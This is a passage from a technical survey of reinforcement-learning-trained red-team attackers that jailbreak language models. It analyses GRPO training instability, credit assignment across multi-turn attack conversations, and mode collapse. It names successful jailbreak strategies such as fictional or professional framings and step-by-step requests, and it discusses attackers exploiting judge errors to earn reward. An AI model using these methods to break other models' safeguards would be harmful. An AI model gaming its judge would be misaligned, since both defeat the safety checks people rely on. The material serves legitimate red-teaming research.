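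Over the first three updates, about 4.2 percent of attacks succeeded and 39 percent of groups were mixed. Over the last three, these figures were 40 percent and 89 percent. If all requests were equally hard, the formula would give about 50 percent mixed groups at the start and nearly 100 percent at the end. The actual shares were lower both times, as expected if some requests are much harder than others. In each early round, about three fifths of the 1,536 attacks gave the attacker no training signal, and this share fell as the attacker improved.

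The second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), measured how much the same three runs depended on lone successes. Over the first three updates, groups with a single success supplied between 45 and 66 percent of all positive advantage. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that about twenty attacks out of 1,536 supplied half of the positive advantage. By the last three updates, the share from single-success groups had dropped to between 2 and 8 percent. The attacks kept becoming less varied after this drop, so lone successes can't be the only cause of the narrowing.

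Tava also did three new runs. One trained the target as before, one kept it frozen, and one trained it but halved the attacker's learning rate, which sets the size of each update. For most updates, the estimated KL divergence from the starting model was below 3. The table lists the main exceptions.

| Run | Update | Estimated KL divergence | Largest gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen target | 1 | 192 | 693 |
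| Frozen target | 2 | 2,562 | 10,178 |
| Trained target | 2 | 390 | 1,764 |
| Trained target | 6 | 46 | 156 |
| Trained target | 18 | 979 | not given |

The first two runs used the same settings and random seed, and their set-ups were identical until one of the targets began to train after the second update. The attackers nevertheless generated different texts, and at the first update the estimated divergence was about 2 in one run and 192 in the other, with gradient norms of 6 and 693. Because runs with identical set-ups can differ this much, a difference between two single runs is weak evidence that a change in method had an effect.

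The early spikes fit the idea that a few heavily weighted successes destabilize training. But the spike at update 18 came when successes were much more common, and since the advantage can't exceed 3.87, large weights alone can't produce a gradient norm of 10,178.

The way the code estimates the KL penalty offers a further explanation. For each token, it calculates

$$e^{\delta_t}-\delta_t-1,\qquad \delta_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

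where $y_{<t}$ is the text before the token. The estimate is zero if the starting model and the current attacker give the token the same probability. If the starting model gives it 1,000 times the attacker's probability, that token alone contributes about 992. The gradient of the penalty also grows with this ratio. A few tokens could therefore cause a spike even if the attacker as a whole had not moved very far, and the penalty meant to keep the attacker near its starting point could produce part of the spike.

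Failed attacks could also contribute. If earlier steps in the same update have made a token in a failed attack much more probable, clipping does not cap the weight on the gradient that lowers its probability again. Tava did not measure how much each effect contributed.

The run with the halved learning rate had no comparable spikes. Its estimated divergence stayed at or below 1.2 through update 19, then rose to 4.2 at update 20. Smaller steps probably helped, although this is only one run. They also slowed learning. After twelve updates, 16 percent of this attacker's test attacks succeeded, compared with 50 percent in the run that trained the target at the full learning rate.

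The spikes did not ruin training, unlike many of those in the Echo Trap experiments. The run with the largest spike had a 61 percent success rate after twelve updates, the highest of the three runs.

### Tava's stabilizers

All of these runs already used four techniques to stabilize training.

- **A constant length normalizer.** Standard GRPO averages over the tokens in each attack, so each token in a long attack counts for less. A long failure then gets a weaker penalty per token than a short one, which favours longer output. Tava instead divided by 300, the maximum length in tokens, for every attack. Attacks still grew longer in the first study, by between 16 and 107 percent.
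- **A minimum and maximum number of attacks per update.** The code used only attacks from mixed groups. It skipped the update if there were fewer than 64 of them and drew a random 512 if there were more. The minimum prevents an update on a tiny sample, but four groups with one success each would be enough to meet it. An update could therefore still rest on just four successes.
- **Warm-up.** The learning rate rose gradually over the first four steps of each update. The optimizer adapts its step sizes to the gradients it has seen, and Tava restarted it for every update, so its first steps would otherwise have relied on very little data.
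- **Clipping the probability ratio.** Tava set the limit at 20 percent, which restrains the reward term but doesn't prevent every large gradient.

The code also scaled down any gradient with a norm above 1, so the 10,178 in the table must be the norm before scaling, and the attacker did not take a step thousands of times too large. But scaling leaves the gradient's direction unchanged, so if a few tokens dominate the gradient, they still largely determine the direction of the attacker's update.

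Tava used the four techniques together in every run, so it's unclear from the studies how much each one helped. None of them changes the advantages. When all rewards in a group are identical, the advantages are still zero, and a single success in a group of sixteen still gets an advantage of +3.87.

### Larger groups, resampling and fixed baselines

Larger groups are the simplest way to get more signal, and they work well if successes are only moderately rare. At a 0.1 percent success rate, though, each request needs about 700 attempts for half of the groups to be mixed. Larger groups also raise the maximum weight of a lone success, which is $\sqrt{G-1}$, or about 7.9 in a group of 64. If the total number of attacks stays the same, each round covers fewer requests.

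Another option is to keep sampling until there are enough mixed groups. In a comparison by He and colleagues on maths problems, this raised accuracy from 65.0 to 68.3 percent but required 1.8 times as many generated answers. Red teaming against a strong target could require far more sampling. With groups of sixteen, finding a mixed one takes about seven groups at a 1 percent success rate and about 63 at 0.1 percent.

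Resampling also does little about the large weights. At a 1 percent success rate, about 93 percent of mixed groups of sixteen contain exactly one success, so resampling would fill the batch mostly with such groups. Having more of them should average out some of the random variation, but the batch would favour requests on which the target already fails sometimes, and the hardest requests would rarely appear.

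A fixed baseline provides a training signal from every group without extra computation. Nie and colleagues gave each success an advantage of +1 and each failure −1, regardless of the group's other results. When every attempt in a group fails, training makes all of them less probable. On average this makes success more likely, because some of the probability taken from failures shifts to successful answers. With groups of four, accuracy on the grade-school problems was 73.8 percent, compared with 28.4 percent for the standard method. With groups of eight the gap was much smaller, 85.8 against 81.7 percent, and on a harder set of problems the fixed baseline did slightly worse.

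There is good reason to doubt that the fixed baseline would work as well for an attacker that rarely succeeds. A baseline near the true success rate makes the gradient estimate less noisy, and the fixed baseline is equivalent to assuming a rate of 50 percent. If successes and failures have gradients of similar size, the estimate is about 15 percent noisier relative to the signal than with a baseline at the true rate when that rate is 25 percent, and about five times as noisy when it is 1 percent. Even in the maths experiments with groups of four, results with the fixed baseline ranged from 64.6 to 90.1 percent between runs. The fixed baseline also keeps reinforcing attacks on requests where every attempt already succeeds, which standard GRPO would not do.

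In a similar method, He and colleagues added made-up rewards to silent groups when calculating the mean and standard deviation, so that the real attempts no longer had an advantage of zero. In their comparison, accuracy rose to 74.1 percent without any extra generated answers. But in a group of failures, every attempt gets the same negative advantage, so a near miss is penalized as much as a hopeless attempt. They acknowledge that the method also biases the gradient.

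If no attack ever succeeds, larger groups and resampling give the attacker nothing to learn from. A fixed baseline or made-up rewards would still change the attacker, but only by making it less likely to repeat whatever it had just tried.

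## Credit assignment across the turns of a conversation

An attacker may need several messages to succeed, but it receives one result for all of them. Credit assignment means working out which messages contributed to that result. The simplest approach, broadcast credit, gives every turn the same advantage. Unmodified GRPO does this with conversations.

Credit assignment is a separate problem from sparse rewards and from poor exploration, where the attacker never tries the messages that would work. An attacker that succeeds in half of its conversations has neither of those problems, but if each success took five messages, its rewards still don't show which of those messages to repeat.

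### One deciding turn out of five

Suppose a conversation has five turns and only the attacker's second message affects whether the attack succeeds. For that message, the attacker picks one of two approaches with equal probability. One succeeds in 40 percent of conversations and the other in 10 percent.

Relative to the overall success rate of 25 percent, a success is worth +0.75 and a failure −0.25. (GRPO would also divide by the standard deviation, which doesn't affect the argument.) The better approach averages +0.15 and the worse one −0.15. Training therefore favors the better approach on average, even though it penalizes that approach in the 60 percent of cases where the conversation fails.

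The trouble is that the other four turns get the same numbers. Write $g_t$ for the direction in weight space that makes the message at turn $t$ more probable. With broadcast credit, one conversation contributes

$$\hat A\,(g_1+g_2+g_3+g_4+g_5)$$

to the update, and only $\hat A\,g_2$ contains anything worth learning. If the five turns contribute equal and independent noise, four fifths of the noise comes from turns that did not matter. Crediting only the second turn would remove that part, so broadcast credit needs about five times as many conversations for an equally precise update.

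The equal split is a simplification, since a long or unpredictable message contributes more noise than a short, predictable one. But noise from one turn also affects the others, because the same weights generate all five messages.

### Irrelevant turns cancel out on average

*Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that broadcast credit over-rewards redundant turns in successful conversations and gives too little credit to useful turns in failed ones. This is true of individual conversations, but not on average.

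Let $h_t$ be the conversation before turn $t$ and $x_t$ the attacker's next message. If the choice of message makes no difference to the result, the advantage is independent of $x_t$ once $h_t$ is fixed. The expected update from that turn is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x_t\mid h_t)\,\big|\,h_t\big]=\mathbb{E}[\hat A\mid h_t]\sum_{x}\pi_\theta(x\mid h_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x\mid h_t)=\mathbb{E}[\hat A\mid h_t]\;\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

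The sum reduces to the gradient of the total probability of all messages, which is always 1 and so has a gradient of zero.

Suppose the attacker words its fourth message in style A 70 percent of the time and in style B 30 percent of the time, and the choice doesn't affect whether the attack succeeds. Ten successful conversations should contain about seven A's and three B's. The policy gradient pushes harder on rarer choices, so each A moves the attacker towards A by 0.3 units and each B moves it away by 0.7. With seven A's and three B's, the pushes total 2.1 units in each direction and cancel.

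Only about 27 percent of batches of ten would have exactly seven A's. A batch with eight A's and two B's moves the attacker a full unit towards A for no good reason. The next batch may push it back or further the same way.

Broadcast credit does harm mainly by adding variance in finite samples. This is worst when successes are rare, because every message in a lone successful conversation receives the same large advantage, whether or not it helped. A KL penalty would tend to pull the attacker back from accidental changes, but He, Wen and colleagues set theirs to zero.

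### Where the cancellation fails

The calculation assumes that samples are fresh from the current attacker and weighted equally. Training code often violates these assumptions, and updates can then consistently shift the probability of irrelevant turns in one direction.

Dividing by length is one cause. He, Wen and colleagues use a version of GRPO that divides each message's contribution by its number of tokens. Suppose a conversation is already going well after the second turn, so its expected advantage is positive. The attacker then chooses at random between a 20-token message and a 40-token one, and the choice does not affect the result. The short message gets twice the weight, so the updates no longer cancel and the attacker learns to favor short messages. If the conversation is going badly, it learns to favor long ones instead.

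Reusing samples also causes bias. After one step on a batch, the attacker's weights have already adapted to chance features of that batch, and a second step on the same conversations reinforces this adaptation. The probability ratio in GRPO corrects for the change in the attacker's output probabilities, but not for the weights' dependence on the reused samples. Clipping can also remove some gradient terms that would have cancelled others.

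Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards is less of a problem here. It changes how much each request counts, so training no longer follows the success rate exactly. But it multiplies every turn in a conversation by the same number, which doesn't depend on an irrelevant message.

Guo and colleagues report a case of misplaced credit. Their attacker must mark which part of its output is private reasoning and which part is the message. After fine-tuning, almost none of its outputs were malformed, but during reinforcement learning the share rose to over 70 percent. They attribute the rise to negative advantages in about 60 percent of early conversations, which penalized the correct formatting marks along with everything else.

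When they applied negative advantages to the formatting marks, nearly all conversations contained a malformed turn within 40 steps, and the reward collapsed to almost zero. When they stopped doing so, fewer than half of the conversations contained one for most of training. Their code also discards malformed outputs before the update, which may have contributed to the collapse. The attacker is never penalized for a malformed output, so nothing offsets the penalties on well-formed ones.

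### How many turns matter?

He, Wen and colleagues tried to measure how many turns matter by removing one attacker message and the target's reply to it from a finished conversation. They kept the attacker's final message unchanged, had the target write a new final reply, and had the judge score that reply.

In successful conversations, removing a turn made the final reply safe in 47.1 percent of cases. These turns count as attack-critical, and the other 52.9 percent as redundant. In failed conversations, 94.1 percent of removals made no difference, so those turns count as neutral. The remaining 5.9 percent turned a safe reply into a harmful one, which suggests that the removed turn had hindered the attack.

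These figures make the five-turn example look too pessimistic. The test never removes the final message, so a successful five-turn conversation has four turns to test, and about two of them would be redundant. If the final message always matters, the irrelevant turns contribute roughly two fifths of the noise rather than four fifths.

However, the test has several weaknesses, and He, Wen and colleagues call it an approximation. One weakness is that turns interact. If either of two messages is enough to set up the attack, removing one leaves the other in place, so the test labels both as redundant even though removing both would make the attack fail. If both are necessary, removing either makes the attack fail, so the test attributes the whole failure to each.

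Randomness in the target's replies can also make the test wrong. If a final message works 70 percent of the time with or without some earlier turn, removing that turn from a successful conversation and sampling one new reply would make the turn look critical 30 percent of the time. He, Wen and colleagues set the target's temperature to zero, so it picks the most probable token at each step and this source of error should be small in their experiments. But the test replaces the removed turn with a short placeholder, and even a small change in the text can change the outcome when a reply is borderline.

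The judge also introduces errors. A reply counts as harmful if its score passes 0.9, so a drop from 0.91 to 0.89 is enough to label a turn critical. Rewording turns without changing their content would show how often wording alone flips the label.

The figure for failed conversations is the hardest to interpret. If the attacker's final message is weak, removing any one earlier turn will usually leave the attack a failure, even though the earlier turns may have hurt the attack or better ones might have helped it.

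The experiments show that credit assignment is still a problem when rewards are graded and frequent. The reward is the judge's estimated probability, from 0 to 1, that the reply is harmful. Before training, the attacker already succeeded in 29 percent of conversations on average across three targets. Plain GRPO still gives every turn in a conversation the same advantage, however detailed the final score is.

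### Rewards from the current turn onward

A message can't affect rewards that came before it, so an obvious improvement is to credit each turn only with the rewards from that point on. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *MJ*, build this into GRPO and call the result decomposed credit GRPO (DC-GRPO).

Their judge scores the target's reply after every turn. Write $r_{i,t}$ for the score at turn $t$ of conversation $i$. The return from that turn onward is

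$$R_{i,t}=r_{i,t}+\gamma R_{i,t+1}$$

where $\gamma$ can discount later rewards but equals 1 in their experiments. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation over the group at a given turn, with superscripts $r$ for scores and $R$ for returns. Subtracting the means splits the return into an immediate part and a future part:

$$R_{i,t}-\mu^R_t=(r_{i,t}-\mu^r_t)+\gamma\,(R_{i,t+1}-\mu^R_{t+1})$$

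The "dynamic" version of DC-GRPO normalizes the whole return. The "static" version normalizes the two parts separately and then adds them, with a fixed weight $\alpha$ on the future:

$$\hat A^{\text{dynamic}}_{i,t}=\frac{R_{i,t}-\mu^R_t}{\sigma^R_t},\qquad \hat A^{\text{static}}_{i,t}=\frac{r_{i,t}-\mu^r_t}{\sigma^r_t}+\alpha\,\frac{R_{i,t+1}-\mu^R_{t+1}}{\sigma^R_{t+1}}$$

Suppose the reply at turn 2 scores 1 and all the others score 0. If the code gave every turn the total reward, turns 3 to 5 would get credit for a reply that came before them. DC-GRPO credits only the first two turns, though it doesn't identify which of them mattered.

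Park and colleagues describe crediting a message with rewards earned before it as misassignment, and they prove that it can reverse the ranking of two conversations within a batch. But those rewards are already fixed when the attacker writes the message, so by the argument above their effect cancels on average, and removing them mostly reduces noise.

DC-GRPO needs a score after every turn. If the only reward comes at the end, the return is the same from every turn, and the dynamic version becomes broadcast credit. The method therefore avoids the problem of a single delayed verdict, rather than solving it, by using a judge call to score each turn.

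The extra scores also train the attacker to maximize total harm over five replies, so harmful replies at turns 2 to 5 earn more reward than a single harmful reply at turn 5. In successful runs, the dynamic version first succeeded after 1.67 turns on average, compared with 3.06 for SEMA, an earlier reinforcement-learning attacker that plans its messages in advance. The new reward probably explains some of this difference, but the two attackers also differ in other ways.

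The static version can also give trivial fluctuations in a judge's scores as much weight as real successes. If the immediate scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.02 and the later returns have a standard deviation of 1, a difference of 0.02 in the immediate score counts as much as a difference of 1 in the later return.

With three attempts of up to five turns each, the dynamic version succeeded on 98.26 percent of requests and the static version on 97.88 percent, averaged over four targets and three benchmarks. SEMA reached 86.58 percent and *TROJail*, another trained attacker, 86.23 percent.

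Much of this lead comes from a better starting model. Park and colleagues used a newer Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, while their SEMA attacker was an older Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion. When they trained the older model with DC-GRPO, the dynamic version averaged about 89.1 percent and the static version about 92.9 percent. This reduces the lead over SEMA from more than 11 points to between 2.5 and 6.3.

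A better test of credit assignment keeps the attacker model the same and assigns the normalized score of the last reply to every turn. The table gives single-attempt success rates averaged over the three benchmarks. All three attackers trained only against the Llama model.

| Target | Broadcast last-turn score | DC-GRPO, dynamic | DC-GRPO, static |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 87.8% | 87.4% |
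| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 92.9% | 93.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67.6% | 81.7% | 75.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 92.8% | 91.3% | 93.3% |

The gain is about 3 to 4 points on the training target. On the other three targets, most of the gain comes from Gemma. With three attempts per request, the methods perform nearly equally, and on Llama broadcast credit slightly outperforms the dynamic version (97.2 versus 96.8 percent).

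Even this comparison changes both how credit is assigned and which scores are used. DC-GRPO uses the scores from all five turns, while the broadcast version uses only the last. The evaluation counts a harmful reply at any turn as a success, so the broadcast attacker trains for a narrower goal. Broadcasting the total of all five scores would isolate credit assignment better. Park and colleagues analyse that version mathematically but don't include it in this comparison.

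The experiment with $\alpha$ is cleaner, because it changes only the weight on future rewards. With $\alpha=0$, the attacker gets credit only for the immediate reply, and its three-attempt success rate on Llama was 90.6 percent. With $\alpha=1$ it was 97.3 percent. This is good evidence that some turns contribute to success later in the conversation. But on GPT-OSS-20B, a more resistant target that the attacker had not trained against, $\alpha=0$ did better, at roughly 29 percent versus 21 percent.

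### Leave-one-turn-out weights

He, Wen and colleagues also use their removal test during training, in a method called TRACE. For each successful conversation of three or more turns, the code removes each earlier turn in turn and records how far the final harm score drops. It standardizes these drops within the conversation to get $z_t$, limits them to between −3 and 3, and multiplies the usual advantage at turn $t$ by

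$$m_t=(1-\lambda)+\lambda\,(T-1)\,\frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{s<T}e^{z_s}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of turns and $\lambda$ is 0.4. The final turn always has a weight of 1, and the weights average 1 over the conversation.

In the five-turn example, suppose removing turn 2 lowers the score by 0.9 and removing any other turn has no effect. Turn 2 gets a weight of 1.83, and turns 1, 3 and 4 get 0.72 each. If every conversation had these weights, the attacker would need about 2.8 times fewer conversations than with broadcast credit to reach the same precision, compared with five times fewer under perfect credit assignment.

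Standardizing also discards the size of the effect. If removing turn 2 lowered the score by 0.009 instead of 0.9, the weights would be the same. A turn that barely changes the judge's score can therefore get as much weight as a decisive one. The weights also favour messages whose removal would break a particular conversation, which are not always the messages that most improve the chance of success.

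For failed conversations, TRACE compares each turn with earlier successes. Before the main training, He, Wen and colleagues run ordinary GRPO against the target and record what successful conversations look like at each turn. Turns in a failed conversation then get a larger penalty if they differ from this pattern in how openly harmful the message is or how closely it relates to the original request. This assumes that new successes will resemble old ones, so a promising new approach that fails through bad luck may get a larger penalty simply for being new.

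The experiments add these parts one at a time. Plain GRPO raised the average single-attempt success rate from 29.0 to 72.4 percent across three targets and three benchmarks. The removal-based weights raised it to 77.5 percent, the failure penalties to 81.6 percent, and an extra penalty for refusals to 85.0 percent. The gain of about 5 points from the removal-based weights is the best evidence for credit assignment, because these weights only redistribute the credit for a result within a conversation, while the failure penalties also bring in information from the earlier runs.

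The paper's headline gain of about 25 percent is over TROJail rather than plain GRPO, and it comes from a version of TRACE trained against two targets at once. TRACE also did better than TROJail under two other judges, but those checks didn't include plain GRPO either.

Even the 5-point gain needs to be replicated, because the confidence intervals that He, Wen and colleagues report cover variation between test requests and attempts, but not between training runs. In Tava's experiments, training runs differed sharply even when their set-ups were identical.

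The removal test increased the time per training step by only 2.4 percent. With the full method, the average number of target calls per conversation rose from 3.08 to 3.16, partly because many successes took just one or two turns and needed no removals. The overhead would be higher for long conversations, since each extra turn needs another reply from the target.

### Heuristic rewards for intermediate turns

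Another approach is to reward signs of progress before the conversation ends. *TROJail* (2025), which apparently first appeared under the name RL-MTJail, adds two such rewards to the result of the whole conversation. They estimate how useful each intermediate message is, based on patterns in successful attacks. Park and colleagues summarize its advantage as

$$\hat A_{i,t}=\hat A^{o}_i+\lambda\,\hat A^{h}_{i,t}$$

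where $\hat A^{o}_i$ comes from the final result and $\hat A^{h}_{i,t}$ from the heuristics. The first term still goes to every turn equally, so the noise from broadcasting remains. The second term adds information about individual turns, provided that the heuristics are right.

The heuristics used to credit individual turns may be wrong. He, Wen and colleagues argue that *TROJail* gives increasing importance to keeping later messages close in meaning to the original request. In their own successful conversations, similarity to the request did not rise much from turn to turn. Against GPT-OSS-20B, the lower end of the range fell from 0.40 at the first turn to 0.32 at the fifth. A heuristic that works for one target can also fail for another, because targets differ in which messages they refuse and in whether an attack can recover from an early refusal.

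The refusal penalty in TRACE illustrates this danger. It is also a heuristic reward, because it penalizes any turn that draws a refusal, whatever happens later. When the attacker was trained and tested on the same Qwen model, adding the penalty raised its success rate from 88.5 to 92.1 percent. When the same attacker was tested on GPT-OSS-20B, the penalty lowered its success rate from 66.2 to 41.4 percent. The attacker had apparently learned what that Qwen model would accept. He, Wen and colleagues therefore omit the penalty when they want attacks that transfer to other targets.

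Heuristic rewards usually take little compute, but tuning them takes work, and an attacker can earn them in conversations where the attack fails. Repeating the training run with $\lambda$ set to zero would isolate their effect.

In the nearest comparison, from the TRACE experiments, a rerun of *TROJail* reached 70.0 percent, slightly below plain GRPO at 72.4 percent. However, He, Wen and colleagues ran *TROJail* from its own published code and for twice as many steps as their usual runs. The heuristics gave no visible advantage, but because of these differences in setup, the result doesn't show that the heuristics did harm.

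### Branching conversations

Branching tests what would have happened if the attacker had sent a different message, rather than no message as in the removal test. In DialTree, the method of Guo and colleagues, the attacker writes four alternative messages at each turn of every conversation still in progress. The target answers each one, and the code continues from the resulting conversations, dropping any that are malformed or off topic.

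Every complete path through the tree gets a pass/fail reward and a single advantage, so each path still gives all its turns the same credit. But the tree makes this credit less noisy. If eight paths share an opening message, that message gets the combined result of eight conversations instead of one. Alternative messages at the same point also share a history, so their results differ only because of what came after it. Comparing each message only with its direct alternatives would make better use of this shared history, but DialTree compares each path with the whole group.

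Counting paths can also distort the credit, because failures keep branching and so take up more of the tree. Suppose an opening has four continuations at turn 2. Two succeed and end there. The other two each branch into four at turn 3, the last turn allowed, and all eight attempts fail. The opening then has two successful paths and eight failed ones, a success rate of 20 percent, although half of its continuations at turn 2 succeeded.

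The main drawback is the number of queries to the target during training. Four branches at each of five turns could produce 1,024 paths, so the code keeps only a random subset at each turn.

In a smaller experiment with two branches per turn, the tree raised the success rate by an average of 9.8 points across three targets, with the same rules for discarding bad conversations in both versions. This effect is large, but it may not come from credit assignment alone, because branching also changes what the attacker explores. Guo and colleagues measured the overlap between training conversations with Self-BLEU, which falls as texts become more varied, and found that it dropped from 0.554 without branching to 0.221 with two branches and 0.160 with four. One could separate the two effects by generating the same trees and varying only how the code assigns the advantages.

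The success rate rose as Guo and colleagues extended conversations from one turn to five, then fell slightly at seven. They suggest that a single reward at the end becomes too sparse and delayed in longer conversations. This would fit with credit assignment getting harder, but they did not test that explanation separately.

### Learned value functions

A value function predicts how much reward will follow from a given point in a conversation. If $V(h_t)$ is the prediction before turn $t$, the credit for that turn is the reward it earns plus the change in the prediction:

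$$\hat A_t=r_t+\gamma V(h_{t+1})-V(h_t)$$

In the five-turn example, a perfect value function starts at 0.25 and stays there after the first turn. It rises to 0.40 if the attacker picks the better approach at the second turn, so that turn gets a credit of +0.15. The third and fourth turns get no credit. If the outcome stays uncertain until the target's last reply, the fifth turn gets +0.60 for a success or −0.40 for a failure. Even perfect predictions therefore leave some noise, but only in the credit for the turn where chance decides the result.

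Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *There are Levels to It*, train a two-level attacker of this kind. At each turn, a high-level model chooses a general style for the next message, and a low-level model writes the message. A value function over whole conversations guides the high-level model, which takes the attacker's goal and the full history as input. The reward at each turn is the harm score of the target's reply minus that of the attacker's message.

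Open-ended conversations hardly ever repeat, so the method assumes that the value function can predict well for conversations it has never seen. It also requires training extra networks alongside the attacker. When successes are very rare, the value function may learn to predict almost zero everywhere, and then it does little to assign credit to earlier turns. Its errors also spread, because the credit for one turn depends on the prediction for the next. If the judge consistently overrates some kind of reply, the value function will learn to give credit to the turns that lead to it.

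Belaire and colleagues also assign credit within a message. The basic version of their calculation masks one token and takes the difference between the message's score with and without it. It reuses the target's original reply, which saves a query for every token. But it then measures how much the token affects the judge's scores, so a token that changed the target's behaviour may get little credit. The full method masks subsets of tokens.

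The method combines a reward at every turn with token-level credit, so a high overall success rate wouldn't show that the value function was responsible. Testing that would require replacing the value function's predictions with a plain group average while keeping everything else the same.

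## What mode collapse means and how it is measured

Mode collapse occurs when an attacker's output concentrates on a few kinds of attack even though other kinds would also succeed. Comparing the attacker's outputs with each other can show the concentration, but finding out whether other kinds would succeed requires testing attacks it no longer writes against the target.

### Levels of collapse

In the narrowest form of collapse, the attacker answers a given request with almost the same message every time. An attacker can also reuse a template. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a template as a fixed frame, such as one persona plus one demand about output format, in which only the request changes.

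In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the term "strategy-level mode collapse" for when an attacker keeps one general approach, such as presenting requests as fiction, but words it differently each time. They point out that two attacks can share almost no words and still use the same strategy.

Collapse onto one category of harm is a separate problem. It happens most easily when the attacker chooses its own topics, as it did in the work of Perez and colleagues (2022). In most recent systems the training code supplies the request, so the attacker can narrow its topics only by straying from that request. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) rewards the attacker partly for staying faithful to the request, to stop it drifting towards easier ones. It isn't always clear whether an attacker has changed the subject, though it arguably has when it turns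 a request for specific instructions into one for general background.

The other distinctions also have borderline cases. Tava counts two attacks as near-duplicates if the cosine similarity of their embeddings (explained below) is above 0.95, but notes that paraphrases of a single template can score below that cutoff.

The line between a template and a strategy is even harder to draw. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained one attacker that presented requests as documentaries, screenplays, training courses or consultancy work. They considered these differences superficial because every version placed the request in a harmless fictional or professional scenario. Song and colleagues treat a similar mixture of a story, an essay and a workplace pretext as real variety. Both views are reasonable, so a claim that an attacker collapsed means little unless it specifies whether the collapse was in templates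 or strategies.

### Falling token entropy

Token entropy measures how uncertain the attacker is about its next token, averaged over a message of $T$ tokens:

$$\bar H=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}H_t,\qquad H_t=-\sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\ln \pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The inner sum is over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the natural logarithm means the entropy is in nats. Token entropy often falls when an attacker collapses, but it is a poor measure of how many templates or strategies the attacker uses.

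Token entropy can rank an attacker that uses one template as far more varied than an attacker that uses sixteen. Suppose one attacker picks one of sixteen templates with equal probability and copies it word for word. The choice of template contributes $\ln 16$, or about 2.8 nats, to the whole message, which is only 0.014 nats per token over 200 tokens. Another attacker that always uses the same template, but chooses freely among synonyms, could easily average 1 nat per token.

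Bullwinkel and colleagues found a real case like this. They trained an attacker with a method that balances token-level changes to keep entropy from collapsing, and entropy stayed between 0.89 and 1.17 nats. Yet almost all the sampled attacks they read presented the request as a thriller or crime novel, as attacks did without the method. They read examples rather than counting framings, but that is enough to show that stable token entropy doesn't rule out a dominant framing.

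### Judge exploitation and justified convergence

An attacker exploits the judge when it earns rewards for attacks that didn't work. This is separate from mode collapse, because an attacker can exploit the judge in many different ways, or collapse onto an attack that does work.

An attacker can exploit the judge and collapse at the same time. Suppose two kinds of attack each truly succeed 20 percent of the time, but the judge also wrongly accepts 15 percent of the first kind's failures. The first kind then earns a reward 32 percent of the time and the second only 20 percent. An attacker that converges on the first kind is exploiting the judge's errors, and it has also collapsed, because the second kind works just as well.

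In practice, it can be difficult to tell which of these is happening. Tava found that attacks resembling earlier successes succeeded more often than others, but could not determine whether this was due to the judge's preferences, a weakness in the target or the content of the attacks. One classifier gave all the verdicts, and nobody checked them by hand.

Convergence is justified if only one kind of attack works. That is hard to prove, since a hundred failed attempts at an alternative are still compatible with a success rate of about 3 percent. Which attacks work also depends on the target. When Song and colleagues labelled successful attacks, fictional framing was the most common strategy against GPT-5-mini, while asking for instructions step by step was the most common against Claude Opus 4.6. An attacker that is right to converge on one strategy against its training target could therefore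 still test other targets too narrowly.

The hardest case is an alternative that works slightly less well. Late in two of Tava's runs, attacks with the most common opening succeeded about 60 percent of the time, and the rest about 50 percent. An attacker that only maximizes its success rate should drop the second group entirely. For a tester who wants to find the target's weaknesses, though, that would be mode collapse, because the alternatives still work. (The attacks without the common opening may still share its strategy, so these figures don't show that a different strategy would work.)

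### Overlap of word sequences

The simplest measures of variety compare sequences of consecutive words, called n-grams. If $S_i$ and $S_j$ are the sets of three-word sequences in two attacks, their Jaccard distance is

$$d_J(i,j)=1-\frac{|S_i\cap S_j|}{|S_i\cup S_j|}$$

It is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Self-BLEU is similar, but a higher value means more repetition. It scores each attack by how many of its n-grams appear in the other attacks, then averages the scores.

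Both measures detect copied text well but paraphrases poorly. If an attacker replaces every third word of a message, no three-word sequence stays the same. The Jaccard distance is then 1, although two thirds of the words are unchanged and the template is the same.

A shared opening barely affects the measure either. A 60-word attack contains 58 three-word sequences, and a four-word opening accounts for only two of them, so two attacks that share only that opening still have a distance of about 0.98. This helps explain why Tava's three-word measure hardly changed during training while a single opening came to dominate the attacks.

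Tava also tracks the share of attacks that begin with the most common four-word opening. This detects a repeated opening directly, but a small change to the first sentence is enough to hide the template again.

### Distance between embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model, called an encoder, assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For $n$ attacks on request $b$ with embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_n$, the mean pairwise cosine distance is

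$$d_b=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\frac{e_i\cdot e_j}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_j\rVert}\right)$$

Embeddings can recognize some paraphrases that n-grams miss, but the mean distance between embeddings doesn't show how many kinds of attack there are. For example, a set of eight attacks might contain four identical copies of each of two templates, with a distance of 0.4 between the templates. Of the 28 pairs, 12 have a distance of 0 and 16 have a distance of 0.4, so the mean is about 0.23. Eight different attacks, each about 0.23 from all the others, would get the same score.

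Values from different papers are rarely comparable, because the encoders differ and some formulas, including Song and colleagues', divide the distance by two. Message length also affects the distance. In Tava's untrained attackers, the shortest third of pairs had an average distance of 0.24 to 0.26, and the longest third about 0.20 to 0.21. An attacker that only learned to write longer messages could therefore look less varied.

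### Attack diversity retention

Attack diversity retention (ADR) compares a trained attacker with its own starting point. Number the test requests from 1 to $m$, and write $d_b(u)$ for the mean pairwise distance on request $b$ after $u$ updates, so that $u=0$ is the attacker before training. Tava divides the total distance after training by the total before it:

$$\mathrm{ADR}(u)=\frac{d_1(u)+d_2(u)+\dots+d_m(u)}{d_1(0)+d_2(0)+\dots+d_m(0)}$$

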